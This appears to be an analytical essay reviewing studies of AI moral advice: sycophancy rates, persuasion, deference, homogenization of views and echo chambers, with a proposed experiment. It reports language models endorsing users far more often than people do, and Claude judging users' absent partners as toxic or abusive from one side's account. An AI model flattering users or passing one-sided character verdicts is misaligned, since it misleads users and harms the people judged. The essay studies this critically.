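In *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025) gave 1,269 online participants the bridge dilemma, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pushes a stranger off a bridge into its path. Each participant first read a short exchange in which someone asked whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. The answer recommended the sacrifice or advised against it, with or without an argument. The researchers told some participants that ChatGPT had written the answer and others that it came from a "moral advisor". Participants then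 said whether pushing the stranger was right.

| Source and form of the advice | Said pushing was right, after advice to push | Said pushing was right, after advice not to |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, with an argument | 70% | 27% |
| ChatGPT, without an argument | 77% | 23% |
| Moral advisor, with an argument | 75% | 18% |
| Moral advisor, without an argument | 78% | 19% |

The recommendation made a difference of 43 to 59 percentage points, but neither the argument nor the source had a significant effect. Participants who followed the advice attributed less moral authority to ChatGPT than to the moral advisor but found ChatGPT's advice more plausible, even though the wording was the same. Krügel and colleagues suggest that people in a dilemma accept any advice that gets them out of it and decide afterwards that the advice was reasonable.

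Every participant received advice, so the experiment can't show how much either recommendation changed what people would otherwise have thought. Participants also had nothing at stake and were reading someone else's conversation with an early version of ChatGPT. Someone who has argued with her brother for months about their father's care may be much harder to influence.

In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), 53 people in Hong Kong rated, on a nine-point scale, the immorality of acts such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. They then discussed four of the acts with a chatbot that argued against their ratings, for leniency if the rating was above five and for strictness if it was below five. They discussed four other acts with a chatbot that avoided moral questions. Two weeks later, 47 of them returned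 and rated the acts again.

| What the chatbot argued for | Participants | Rating before | Right after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A more lenient judgment | 47 | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| A stricter judgment | 26 | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Neither (no moral discussion) | 47 | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

Teng and colleagues report immediate effects of 0.74 to 1.58 standard deviations (Cohen's d) and effects of 1.04 to more than 2 after two weeks. These are large, although the shift toward leniency was only half a point on the scale. The ratings did not change significantly between the second test and the third, although the researchers say the effects grew over the two weeks.

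Part of the change may have another explanation. People who give an extreme rating tend to give a more moderate one next time, even if nobody has tried to persuade them. The chatbot always argued toward the middle of the scale, so this tendency would look like persuasion. The neutral conversations don't rule it out, because they covered both high and low ratings, which would move in opposite directions and cancel out. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses exclude this explanation. A chatbot that sometimes argued for more extreme ratings would be a better test.

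They also conclude that participants were unaware of the influence, because the participants found both chatbots equally likable and convincing. But people can notice that someone is trying to persuade them and still like that person.

Experiments in Tomaino's *From People to Prompts* (2026) suggest why conversations with an AI might be persuasive. An AI tried to change participants' minds while presenting itself either as an AI or as a person. Participants argued back less when they thought it was an AI, because they doubted they could change its mind. Arguing back leads people to think of more reasons for their own view, so those who didn't were easier to persuade. Presenting itself as an AI gave it no advantage when participants couldn't reply. That fits the bridge experiment, in which nobody could reply and ChatGPT was no more persuasive than the moral advisor.

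This is a problem for Lang's co-reasoning, which relies on the user to challenge the adviser's picture of her. Telling users that the AI can be persuaded may be a simple way to reduce this problem. When Tomaino and his colleague did this, participants argued with the AI more and it became less persuasive.

### How often assistants take the user's side

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) measured how often 11 language models endorse what a user has done or plans to do. The models included GPT-5, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 1.5 Flash.

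| Type of prompt | Number of prompts | Endorsement by people | Average endorsement by models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests for personal advice | 3,027 | 39% | 87% |
| Posts on r/AmITheAsshole whose writers readers had blamed | 2,000 | 0%, by selection | 51% |
| Statements about harmful, dishonest or illegal acts | 6,560 | Not measured | 47% |

According to the paper's abstract, the models affirmed users "49% more often than humans", but the underlying figures show that this gap is in percentage points. A table in the preprint, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, gives 39.1% for people answering requests for advice and between 77% and 94% for the models. The models' average of 87% is about 48 points higher than the human rate, so they endorsed users more than twice as often as people did. The Decoder also reports the gap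 in points, from 38 for the least agreeable model to 55 for the most. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* instead describes a model as 49 percent more likely than a person to affirm the user's view.

These percentages count only answers that an LLM labeled as explicit endorsements or explicit objections. The LLM also labeled some answers as implicit endorsements and others as neutral or irrelevant, but Cheng and colleagues left these out because human annotators couldn't reliably tell them apart. For requests for advice, this excluded 57% to 86% of each model's answers and 68% of the human answers.

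Calculations from the same table show that, across all answers, people explicitly endorsed what the user was doing 12% of the time and objected 19% of the time. The models endorsed it in 11% to 40% of their answers but objected in only 2% to 7%. Two of the models endorsed users' actions about as rarely as people did, but all 11 objected much less often than people.

The 47% figure for harmful acts has the same limitation. The models explicitly endorsed those acts in between 4% and 18% of all answers. Each prompt was a single sentence from an advice forum post, so the models lacked the rest of the story. Even so, some of the acts, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto a university document, would be hard to excuse in any context.

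### What happens after one agreeable conversation

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes from the forum in which readers had blamed the writer. One writer had told his parents about his wife's pregnancy while visiting his brother, whose own wife had miscarried three weeks earlier. Participants then read a reply saying the writer was in the right or in the wrong. In the third experiment, 800 people recalled a conflict of their own and discussed it with a version of GPT-4o for eight rounds.

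The table shows how people who received the agreeable advice differed from those who received the critical advice, on seven-point scales. The measure of willingness to repair the relationship combined people's willingness to apologize, act to improve the situation, and change their own behavior.

| | Imagined dispute, replies in different tones (804 people) | Imagined dispute, replies labeled human or AI (801 people) | Own conflict, live chat (800 people) |
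|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +2.04 (62% higher) | +1.53 (43% higher) | +1.04 (25% higher) |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.45 (28% lower) | −1.03 (21% lower) | −0.49 (10% lower) |

Participants also wrote to the other person in the dispute. Of those given critical advice, 75% apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those given agreeable advice. Yet participants rated the agreeable answers 9% to 15% higher in quality. They trusted the agreeable adviser more and were about 13% more willing to use it again.

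A warm, informal tone didn't change how much the advice influenced participants' judgments. Neither did telling them that it came from a person, although they trusted the adviser more when told it was a person. Agreeable advice had a stronger effect on people who thought the adviser was objective. *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026) describes three other experiments in which people considered agreeable chatbots unbiased and disagreeable ones highly biased. If people judge an adviser's fairness this way, they will be least cautious when it flatters them.

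The live experiment doesn't show how much of the difference came from flattery. According to the preprint by Cheng and colleagues, the researchers told the agreeable chatbot to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and told the other to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", whatever the user had done. But they had asked for ambiguous conflicts, in which either side might have a good case, so some participants in the critical group may have lost confidence in a sound position. The difference of 1.04 points combines any such loss with whatever confidence the agreeable chatbot added.

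Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral comparison, partly because people often took neutral answers as agreement. They also measured intentions immediately after the conversation, not whether anyone later apologized. The imagined disputes offer clearer evidence that the agreeable advice was bad, because the forum's readers had blamed the writer. But participants in those disputes had no relationship to lose.

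The critical chatbot also regularly asked users to consider how the other person might see the conflict, while the agreeable one did so in fewer than 10% of its answers. Raising the other person's view might account for some of the benefit of the critical advice, and an adviser could do that without condemning the user. The experiment didn't test its effect separately.

### Comparing agreement and challenge with an ordinary chatbot

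In an experiment by Hall and Hart, published in *Computers in Human Behavior* in 2026, 438 participants each picked a relationship problem that mattered to them and discussed it with an agreeable, a challenging or an ordinary chatbot. Lee (2026) describes the results in *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* ("It is people who choose the AI that agrees"). Participants who talked to the agreeable chatbot enjoyed the conversation more and were keener to use the chatbot again. Those who talked to the challenging one felt they had learned more, and they wrote longer messages that explained their thinking in more depth.

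The ordinary chatbot's effects were close to those of the agreeable one, which suggests that the agreeable condition in such experiments is not unrealistically extreme. When Cheng and colleagues gave GPT-4o and GPT-5 the conversations from their live experiment, both models endorsed users about as often as the chatbot instructed to agree had. Some newer models that Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested rarely agreed with users' false claims, so an ordinary chatbot may now be less agreeable on moral questions too.

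Hall and Hart interpret the longer messages as a sign of mental effort, but people also write more when they are defending themselves. In Tomaino's experiments, arguing back made people harder to persuade. A user who spends ten minutes explaining to a challenging assistant why she was right to shout at her sister may think hard and still become more certain of it. To find out whether the challenge helped, researchers would also have to check whether people understood the other person better afterwards or handled the problem better.

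### Assistants as moral arbiters in real conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied how often people let an assistant make moral judgments for them in ordinary life, which experiments can't show. They used Claude models to rate 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025 for three risks: that the user would form false beliefs, make moral judgments that don't reflect her own values, or act against those values.

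Ratings for the second risk ran from none to severe. The rating was none if the assistant helped the user clarify her own values and offered several perspectives. It was moderate if she regularly let the assistant decide what was right and wrong, for example by asking whether she was a good person, and severe if she systematically handed her moral judgments over to it.

Severe cases occurred in between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations. Sharma and colleagues examined 7,883 conversations rated moderate or severe, or about one in 190 if those were all such cases in the sample. Moderate or severe cases of any of the three risks occurred in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and in less than 1% of those about software.

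In these conversations, users asked questions such as "am I wrong" and "what should I do", and Claude often answered by judging someone's character. Users rarely objected to these judgments, which were most often about someone in their lives whose side of the story Claude had not heard. Claude called partners toxic, narcissistic or abusive, and told some users to leave.

The researchers found no case in which a user had clearly adopted a moral judgment that conflicted with her own values. This doesn't reassure them, because they could detect such a case only if the user recognized the problem and said so in the same conversation. They did find users who regretted sending messages that Claude had written for them, including one who protested that "it wasn't me".

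In a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, the conversations with a moderate or severe risk received a higher share of positive ratings than average. This fits the experiments in which people preferred agreeable advice, but people who rate conversations may not be typical, and they tend to rate them before they know how the advice turned out.

The AI's severity ratings fell within one level of the human ones more than 95% of the time, but the scale has only four levels, so the AI could still have confused mild cases with moderate ones. As Sharma and colleagues say, people also sometimes defer to others' judgment for good reasons, and a user who asks a direct question may just want a second opinion.

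They also count more than flattery as harm, arguing that an assistant that replaces a user's values with its own may disempower her even if it means well. By this standard, a stern generic adviser could do as much harm as a flattering one. Tailored advice might avoid that problem if it represented the user's values correctly, but she could still come to rely on it for judgments she used to make herself.

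### When agreement helps and criticism harms

Sometimes the user is right and needs to hear it. If the woman in van Nuenen's study whose husband monitored her phone asked whether she was overreacting, an honest adviser would say that she wasn't. An adviser that urged her to apologize, or to see things from his side, could keep her in danger. Cheng and colleagues treat a lower willingness to repair a relationship as a harm, and it probably is in most of the everyday conflicts they studied, but in her case it could be a benefit.

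An assistant that always objected would also advise very differently from people. When people took a clear position on the requests for advice, they endorsed the user's action 39% of the time. An assistant that never endorsed it would be 39 percentage points below the human rate, nearly as far as the models were above it.

The experiments give no reason to remove sympathy from an assistant's answers. Cheng and colleagues told both chatbots in the live experiment to be polite and acknowledge the user's feelings, so the chatbots differed in how they judged the user's conduct rather than how kindly they spoke.

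A harsh adviser may also make people harsher toward others. In the Hong Kong study, participants whom the chatbot had urged to judge an act more strictly also wanted more severe punishment for it two weeks later. This result comes from at most 26 people, and the study's other findings on punishment were inconsistent. But it points to a risk in advice about other people. An assistant that avoids flattering Ben by criticizing him might also be unfairly severe about his sister.

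Criticism also does no good if people won't listen to it. People who think a critical chatbot is biased can ignore it or switch to one that agrees with them. The timing of criticism matters too. About one in 300 of the conversations Sharma and colleagues studied showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable, for instance in an acute crisis. Someone in that state may need reassurance and practical help before she can consider whether she was at fault.

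### How to test advice based on a person's considered values

These studies concern flattery, persuasion and deference. None of them established what people valued on reflection and then gave them advice openly based on those values, so they can't show whether tailored advice has the same effects as flattery. An experiment could test this by separating what people value from what they hope to hear.

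The researchers would recruit people who face a real decision or dispute with moderate stakes. A week or more before giving any advice, they would ask each participant to judge several cases and say which considerations mattered most. A few days later, the participant would correct and confirm a summary of her values. This would partly answer Liu and colleagues' objection that a single statement captures only a passing state of mind. She would also say what she hoped to do. Independent judges who didn't know her hopes would then work out what she should do according to her confirmed values.

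The researchers would randomly assign each participant to one of three advisers. Two of the advisers would always give the same verdict as each other when the participant's values support what she hopes to do, and a different pair would always agree when her values don't support it.

| Participant's situation | Agreeable adviser | Critical adviser | Tailored adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her values support what she hopes to do | In favor | Against | In favor |
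| Her values oppose what she hopes to do | In favor | Against | Against |

Ana is in the first situation, because she values independence and hopes to stay in the city. The agreeable and tailored advisers reach the same verdict there, so any difference in their effects would come from the tailored adviser's explanation of how the verdict follows from the participant's values. The version of Ana who shares Ben's beliefs but still hopes to stay away is in the second situation, which provides the more important test. If tailored advice works as its defenders hope, people in this situation who receive it should be more willing to reconsider than those who receive agreeable advice. They might also accept the verdict more readily than those who hear it from the critical adviser, since the tailored adviser would appeal to something they already believe.

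A fourth group could receive the tailored adviser's verdict without being told that it was based on their values, which would show whether telling them matters. Other groups could talk to a generic adviser, talk to a Socratic one, or write about the problem without an assistant. The group without an assistant would provide the baseline that Cheng and colleagues lacked.

Participants would rate how sure they were that they were right before the advice, immediately after it, and two weeks and six months later. The researchers would also ask what they had done, whether they still endorsed it, and whether their values had shifted to match the advice. Where possible, they would ask the other person in the dispute how the participant had behaved since, because participants who have been flattered may be satisfied with how they handled a dispute even if they handled it badly.

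Such an experiment would have to be large. The confidence interval for willingness to repair a relationship in the live chat experiment implies that individual answers had a standard deviation of about 1.9 points. Researchers would therefore need roughly 900 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of a quarter of a point, about half the effect that Cheng and colleagues found. For the more important test, all of these people would need to hold values that oppose what they hope to do. If only a third of volunteers did, researchers would have to screen about 2,700 people per group. An AI company could recruit them from its own users far more cheaply than a university could, but it would have to commit in advance to judging the advisers by something other than how many people came back.

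## Whether tailored advice preserves moral diversity or builds echo chambers

Such an experiment would show how tailored advice affects the people who take it, but not how it affects the range of moral views in a society. Defenders of tailoring hope it will stop a few assistants from drawing everyone toward the same opinions. Critics fear that users will hear only their own opinions repeated. Both could be right, because people can disagree as much as before while hearing less from those they disagree with.

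### How narrow the default advice is

In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Nozza and colleagues (2026) compared models' moral judgments with the full spread of human judgments, not just the majority verdict. They had GPT-4o-mini retell posts from r/AmITheAsshole without the forum's usual phrasing, then kept the 1,618 dilemmas that the model no longer identified as forum posts. Each had judgments from about 32 people. They put every dilemma to ten models as many times as people had judged it, and compared how often people and models found the conduct acceptable.

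On average, these shares differed by 25 percentage points for the GPT models and 28 for the Claude models. The models did well on dilemmas that nearly everyone judged the same way. Where people were almost evenly divided, the difference for the GPT models rose to about 34 points, and even the best models often kept giving the same verdict. Russo and colleagues point out that people probably need advice most in these divided cases.

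Combining all the models' answers reduced the average gap from the human split, but only to 22 points. If the models disagreed with one another as much as people do, the combination should have come much closer. So competition between assistants may do little to preserve moral diversity, at least if newer models resemble the ones in this study.

The researchers also sorted the reasons that people and models gave into 60 values. Nine of the ten most common values were the same for both, but the models rarely mentioned any others.

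| Value | Share of models' mentions | Share of people's mentions |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 22.3% | 5.5% |
| Care | 12.7% | 3.9% |
| Well-being | 10.9% | 2.2% |
| Respect | 7.8% | 4.2% |
| Ten most common values together | 81.6% | 35.2% |

This compares one model with a crowd. A person who judged the same dilemma 32 times would also repeat herself, and that would not show that her values are narrow. The repetition matters in an assistant because millions of people consult the same one. The crowd came from a single English-speaking forum, so the range of human values may be wider than these figures suggest.

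### Whether users' views grow more alike

Advice that favors one moral view narrows the range of people's opinions only if they follow it. In an experiment in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026), people talked to a model that followed either deontological principles, which put duties and rules ahead of good results, or utilitarian ones. Compared with a control group, users of the deontological model became more deontological by 0.77 standard deviations, and users of the utilitarian model became more utilitarian by 0.67. A single popular adviser that followed either set of principles could therefore make its users' moral views more alike, while two advisers with opposing principles could move their users' views further apart.

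Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) came closer to testing convergence in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*. They gave 1,510 Americans ten decisions each from a set of 30, and classed eight of the 30 as moral, such as how much of $3 to give a stranger. Participants said which way they were leaning, then either decided at once or first talked to a chatbot for a few minutes.

Without a chatbot, people who leaned in opposite directions made choices about one standard deviation apart. An ordinary chatbot narrowed that gap by 0.22 standard deviations, or about a fifth, even though 62% of the considerations it raised supported the user's leaning. When the researchers told the chatbot to help users feel confident in their leaning, that share rose to 77% and the chatbot no longer had a significant effect on the gap. The ordinary chatbot's effect on moral tasks didn't differ significantly from its effect on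 other tasks. Of the 249 experts the researchers surveyed, 82% had predicted that a sycophantic chatbot would push people further apart.

This result is consistent with the homogenization argument, but some of the convergence may have been learning. The ordinary chatbot also made people more accurate on tasks with a correct answer, so participants may have moved closer together because they noticed something they had missed. The measure covers only the distance between the two sides' averages, so people on the same side could have moved further apart without affecting it. Finally, making a choice about a few dollars is quite different from holding a moral conviction.

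In *DeliberationBench* (2026), about 44% of participants said that talking to a model had changed their views on US political issues, but the gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican hardly moved (+0.03, which could easily be chance). In earlier deliberative polls on the same questions, where people discussed the issues with one another, the gap shrank by 0.31. The researchers had not planned this comparison. Still, it shows that many people can change their minds without the two sides coming closer, for instance because both move in the same direction.

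Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, studied real conversations with ChatGPT's models. After the release of new GPT versions, the range of concepts in users' messages dropped and stayed lower, although in some cases it rose. People use ChatGPT for everything from code to cooking, so a change in that mix could produce the same drop without any change in their values. None of these studies followed the same people's moral views over months or years, the period that matters to the homogenization argument. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) calls the long-run effects on behavior "genuinely unknown".

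### Variety and exposure in an invented example

Suppose four people rate, from 0 to 10, how much of their own lives children should give up for an ailing parent. Two belong to a group that prizes independence and answer 1 and 5, for a mean of 3. The other two belong to a group that prizes filial duty and answer 5 and 9, for a mean of 7. The variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean, is 4 within each group and 8 across all four people. The remaining 4 comes from the difference between the groups' means. Larger groups of equal size with the same means and variances would give the same results.

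The last column of the table measures exposure, as the average distance between a person's own view and the view that the adviser presents.

| Adviser | Views afterward | Total variance | Variance between groups | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic: moves everyone halfway to 5 | 3, 5 and 5, 7 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Group-tailored: moves people halfway to their group's mean | 2, 4 and 6, 8 | 5 | 4 | 2 |
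| Confirming: tells people they are right | 1, 5 and 5, 9 | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| Explaining: sets out the other group's mean view without pressing it | 1, 5 and 5, 9 | 8 | 4 | 4 |

The group-tailored adviser preserves more variety than the generic one, but differences between the groups account for four-fifths of the remaining variety, up from half at the start. The two people who both started at 5 are now at 4 and 6, because each moved toward their own group. If chatbots funnel similar users toward the same conclusions, as Schneider suspects, they would produce this pattern. Advice built on a tradition might also produce it.

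The confirming adviser preserves all the variety but corrects no one. If the person at 1 is neglecting a father who needs her, she will go on doing so. If we assume for simplicity that nobody changes their mind, the explaining adviser also leaves the variance at 8, but everyone has now heard what the other group thinks. Preserving variety and exposing people to each other's views are therefore separate benefits, and an adviser can provide one without the other.

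Among other things, the example leaves out where the generic adviser's position comes from. If the adviser favored 7 instead of 5, the variance would still fall to 2, but the group that prizes duty would keep its mean of 7 while the other group's mean would rise from 3 to 5. According to *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought*, the real narrowing is one-sided in this way and favors the norms of English-speaking and better-off people in the Global North.

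The example also covers only one round of advice. If each new round started where the last one ended, the generic adviser would eventually bring everyone to 5, and the group-tailored adviser would bring everyone to 3 or 7. But people's families, memories and habits may pull them back toward their old views. Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen (2026), in *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use*, built a mathematical model of writers who feel such a pull toward a style of their own. When all of them use the same unchanging language model, each settles on a mixture:

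final style = (1 − λ) × preferred style + λ × the model's style

Here λ is the strength of the pressure to conform. If moral views behaved like this and λ were one half, the variance under generic advice would stay at 2 instead of falling to zero. Thejaswi and colleagues also find that personalized models can preserve differences between writers.

Their model suggests why people's individual choices may not protect variety. A writer who conforms gets clearer prose, but other people bear part of the loss when everyone sounds alike, so writers may conform more than is good for them as a group. Ana might likewise welcome a sensible standard answer about her father, and she has little reason to consider what happens to public opinion if everyone accepts it.

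Assistants also learn from their users, which the example ignores. Qiu and colleagues model a group of users and one assistant who all estimate the same unknown quantity. The users take the assistant's estimate as independent evidence, although it partly repeats their own, so they count the same evidence again and again. Let n be the number of users, a the weight that the assistant gives each user's belief, and b the weight that each user gives the assistant's. A weight of 1 means treating the other's belief as no less reliable than one's own. The group settles on a false belief if

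n × a × b > 1.

Qiu and colleagues argue that personalizing a model merely replaces one echo chamber for everybody with a small one for each user. But their formula suggests that the small ones are harder to create. With 100 users, an echo chamber forms if the users and the assistant give each other's beliefs weights slightly above 0.1. With one user, the product of the two weights, a × b, must exceed 1, so the user or the assistant must give the other's belief more weight than its own. A user who trusts the assistant more than herself could meet this condition. The formula also assumes a correct answer, so it applies more clearly to whether Ana's father is safe alone than to what she owes him.

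### Epistemic bubbles and echo chambers

AI researchers often use "echo chamber" for any setting that repeats people's views back to them. In 2020, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen distinguished echo chambers from epistemic bubbles. In an epistemic bubble, people don't hear other views because their sources leave them out, perhaps by accident. In an echo chamber, people have learned to distrust anyone who holds other views, so they can dismiss opposing arguments even when they hear them. Hearing the missing views can end a bubble but may strengthen an echo chamber, because members expect outsiders to make such arguments and take them as proof that their distrust was justified.

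A tailored adviser is more like a bubble than an echo chamber. If Ben's assistant works only from his values, it may never mention that Ana has a case, but he can still hear it from her and has no special reason to ignore it. The assistant would start to build an echo chamber if it also told him that people who talk about independence are usually making excuses, because he would then dismiss Ana's explanation as an excuse.

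An assistant can help build an echo chamber without any plan to isolate the user. In the conversations that Sharma, McCain and colleagues studied, Claude sometimes called users' partners toxic or narcissistic after hearing only the user's side. A user who believes this has a reason to discount whatever her partner says in reply.

Echo chambers, as Nguyen describes them, are also communities whose members vouch for one another. Someone with an individually tailored adviser has no fellow members, so nobody will punish him for having doubts, but he also misses the arguments over details that people in the same congregation have.

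### Whom people trust and what they ask

Trusting like-minded sources more than others is part of what makes an echo chamber. Eder, Lechner and Jakesch (2025), in *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction*, tested whether people trust AI assistants in this way. In their study, 1,000 people in the UK discussed a public issue, such as experiments on animals or higher taxes on the rich, with a GPT-5 model instructed to argue for one side. Participants rated the model as more trustworthy, competent, warm and persuasive when it shared their opinion, though the correlations were modest (for trust, 0.29 when the model argued in favor and 0.24 when it argued against).

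But participants changed their opinions more after talking to a model that disagreed with them. Some of this difference may come from people's tendency to give milder answers the second time they are asked, which may also have affected the Hong Kong study. If the rest is real, people are poor judges of which assistant has influenced them, and those who choose the adviser that seems most persuasive will tend to choose one that changes their minds less.

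Eder and colleagues assigned the assistants to participants, so they didn't test which ones people would choose. In Conlon and Schwardmann's study, participants found a more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one and were slightly less keen to use it again. The preference for agreeable assistants found in other experiments may therefore have a limit, and ordinary assistants may already have reached it.

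Sharma, Liao and Xiao (2024), in *Generative Echo Chamber?*, studied what people ask when they research a disputed policy, such as forgiving student debt. The participants, all Americans, used either a web search engine or a chatbot running on GPT-4. The neutral systems drew on the same balanced set of documents. To measure how far queries leaned toward the user's existing opinion, the researchers subtracted the share that went against it from the share that favored it.

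| System | Net share of queries favoring the user's opinion |
|---|---|
| Web search | 1.5% |
| Neutral chatbot, without or with links to sources | 15.0% or 16.2% |
| Chatbot biased toward the user's opinion | 42.9% |
| Chatbot biased against the user's opinion | 12.3% |

The contrast with web search is partly misleading, because people who searched the web also chose which links to open, and they opened an average of 4.5 articles that supported their opinion and 3.3 that opposed it. The neutral chatbots didn't change people's opinions either. More worryingly, a like-minded chatbot nearly tripled the one-sidedness of people's questions. An assistant that shares Ben's outlook might lead him to ask how to persuade Ana to come home before asking whether she should.

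Later research is mixed. *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?* (2026) found that people who used an AI chat to look for live events searched a narrower range of categories, so this narrowing isn't limited to politics. But the ordinary chatbots in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment brought opposing sides closer together, even though they favored each user's leaning.

Studies of social media also give some reason to doubt the worst fears about echo chambers. Sharma, Liao and Xiao cite critics who argue that people avoid opposing views less than theory predicts, and that some actively look for them. Qiu and colleagues list many studies that found echo chambers in recommender systems, the software that picks what a user sees next, and several that found the opposite. They add that reviews of the research have reached no firm conclusion. In 2023, Nyhan and colleagues reported in *Nature*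 on an experiment with more than 23,000 Facebook users during the 2020 US election. Showing people about a third less content from like-minded sources had no measurable effect on their political attitudes.

These results may not apply to assistants. A Facebook feed contains posts by many people, some of whom disagree, while an assistant can give Ben a single answer tailored to his values. But few people get all their moral advice from an assistant, and Ben can still talk to his sister, who will argue with him.

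### The same reasoning beneath different values

Tailoring would preserve less diversity than it seems to if assistants cited different values for different users but reached the same verdicts. Russo and colleagues have some evidence against this. They estimated how often people cite each of the 60 values on each topic, used the estimates to draw many short, weighted lists of values, and told models to judge a dilemma by one list at a time. The average gap between models and people fell from 22 points to 8, and from 24 to 11 on 300 dilemmas the researchers had not used before, even though the lists didn't indicate a verdict and a model could have cited the new values for its usual one.

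The gap between the model's verdicts and people's shrank most where people were most divided, from 31 points to 5. Random verdicts would also come close to people's where they split almost evenly. But random verdicts would be a poor match where people agree, so the improvement across all the dilemmas suggests that the values did affect the model's verdicts.

The values also had to be fairly specific. Lists built from six broad moral foundations, such as care and loyalty, brought no improvement, and neither did telling models to answer as people of various ages and genders. If this holds for tailored advice, an assistant that knows only a user's demographic group or a vague label for her values won't represent her moral view.

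The study measured verdicts and the values behind them, not how the models argued from one to the other. A weighted list encourages the same kind of argument for everyone, in which the model adds up the considerations and picks the better total. Not everyone reasons this way. Suppose that Ben's profile gives duty a weight of 0.7 and independence 0.3. If Ana comes home, the plan gains 2 points for duty and loses 5 for independence:

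0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 5 = −0.1

The assistant would tell Ben that Ana should stay away. But if he believes that God commands children to care for their parents, no loss of independence can outweigh that duty. The profile has turned a command into a strong preference. Other people reason from precedents, or ask what someone they admire would do, and a list of weights can't represent those ways of reasoning either.

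*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) cites Simmons's *Moral Mimicry*, in which models matched their justifications to a political label, and another study that found limited variance in models' moral responses. Both findings would make sense if models changed the values they cited more than the way they reasoned, but neither study tests this directly. Researchers could test it by removing the names of values from Ana's and Ben's answers, then asking readers which sibling each answer was for. If readers could tell only from the verdict, the siblings would be hearing different conclusions but learning the same way of reaching them.

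### Showing people how others would answer

The simplest remedy is for an assistant to also explain how someone with other values would answer. After advising Ben based on his own values, it could add that a person who put independence first would let Ana stay away as long as their father was safe.

Russo and colleagues merged several sets of values into one answer. They showed 100 people five dilemmas each, with an ordinary answer and a merged one. People rated the merged answers as covering more perspectives and no less clear or useful, but preferred them only 51.6% of the time. A company could probably offer such answers without annoying its users, but it wouldn't attract many new ones by doing so. The researchers didn't test whether readers understood the other perspectives better afterward.

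It may matter that the assistant offers the other answer without being asked. In Sharma, Liao and Xiao's experiment, a chatbot biased against people's opinions hardly changed what they asked, but it seemed to make the essays they wrote afterward more balanced. Eder and colleagues' participants also changed their views more after talking to a model that disagreed with them. People may therefore learn from views they wouldn't have looked for.

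An assistant can't present every other view, so it needs some way to choose. When the advice concerns someone else's conduct, it could start with that person's view, since they will bear the consequences. It would also have to present the view as its holders would. If Ana didn't recognize herself in what Ben's assistant wrote about people like her, the assistant would have misrepresented her view to Ben.

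Showing Ben another view would help him out of a bubble, but not necessarily out of an echo chamber. If he already thinks that people who value independence are selfish, he will take their answer as further evidence of selfishness. He might listen to a member of his own congregation who honors the same commandment but still thinks it is acceptable for Ana to stay in the city. An assistant that knows his tradition could find an argument from someone like that.

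Another option is to show users how many people judged a dilemma each way. *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (2026) tested this kind of information using 54,827 judgments from an online community. How people responded to the group's certainty depended on whether they could also see how divided the group was and whether they were in the minority. Such figures leave out people's reasons. If users in the minority changed their judgments to match the majority, this option would reduce the variety of views without teaching them why others disagreed.

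Designers could also tell a chatbot to argue for moderation. *Facilitating the Integration of LLMs Into Online Experiments With Simple Chat* (2025) describes an experiment by Walter in which such a chatbot made people's views on US support for Ukraine less polarized. The effect was weaker a month later and appeared only in some participants. Even if it worked on everyone, this approach has a different aim, since it would move all four people in the example toward 5, as the generic adviser does.

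In the deliberative polls, people heard the other side's reasons from those who held them. Ben's assistant could similarly suggest that he ask Ana what she thinks she owes their father before he tells her what he thinks. He would then hear her actual view, which might differ from what an assistant would guess from the word "independence".
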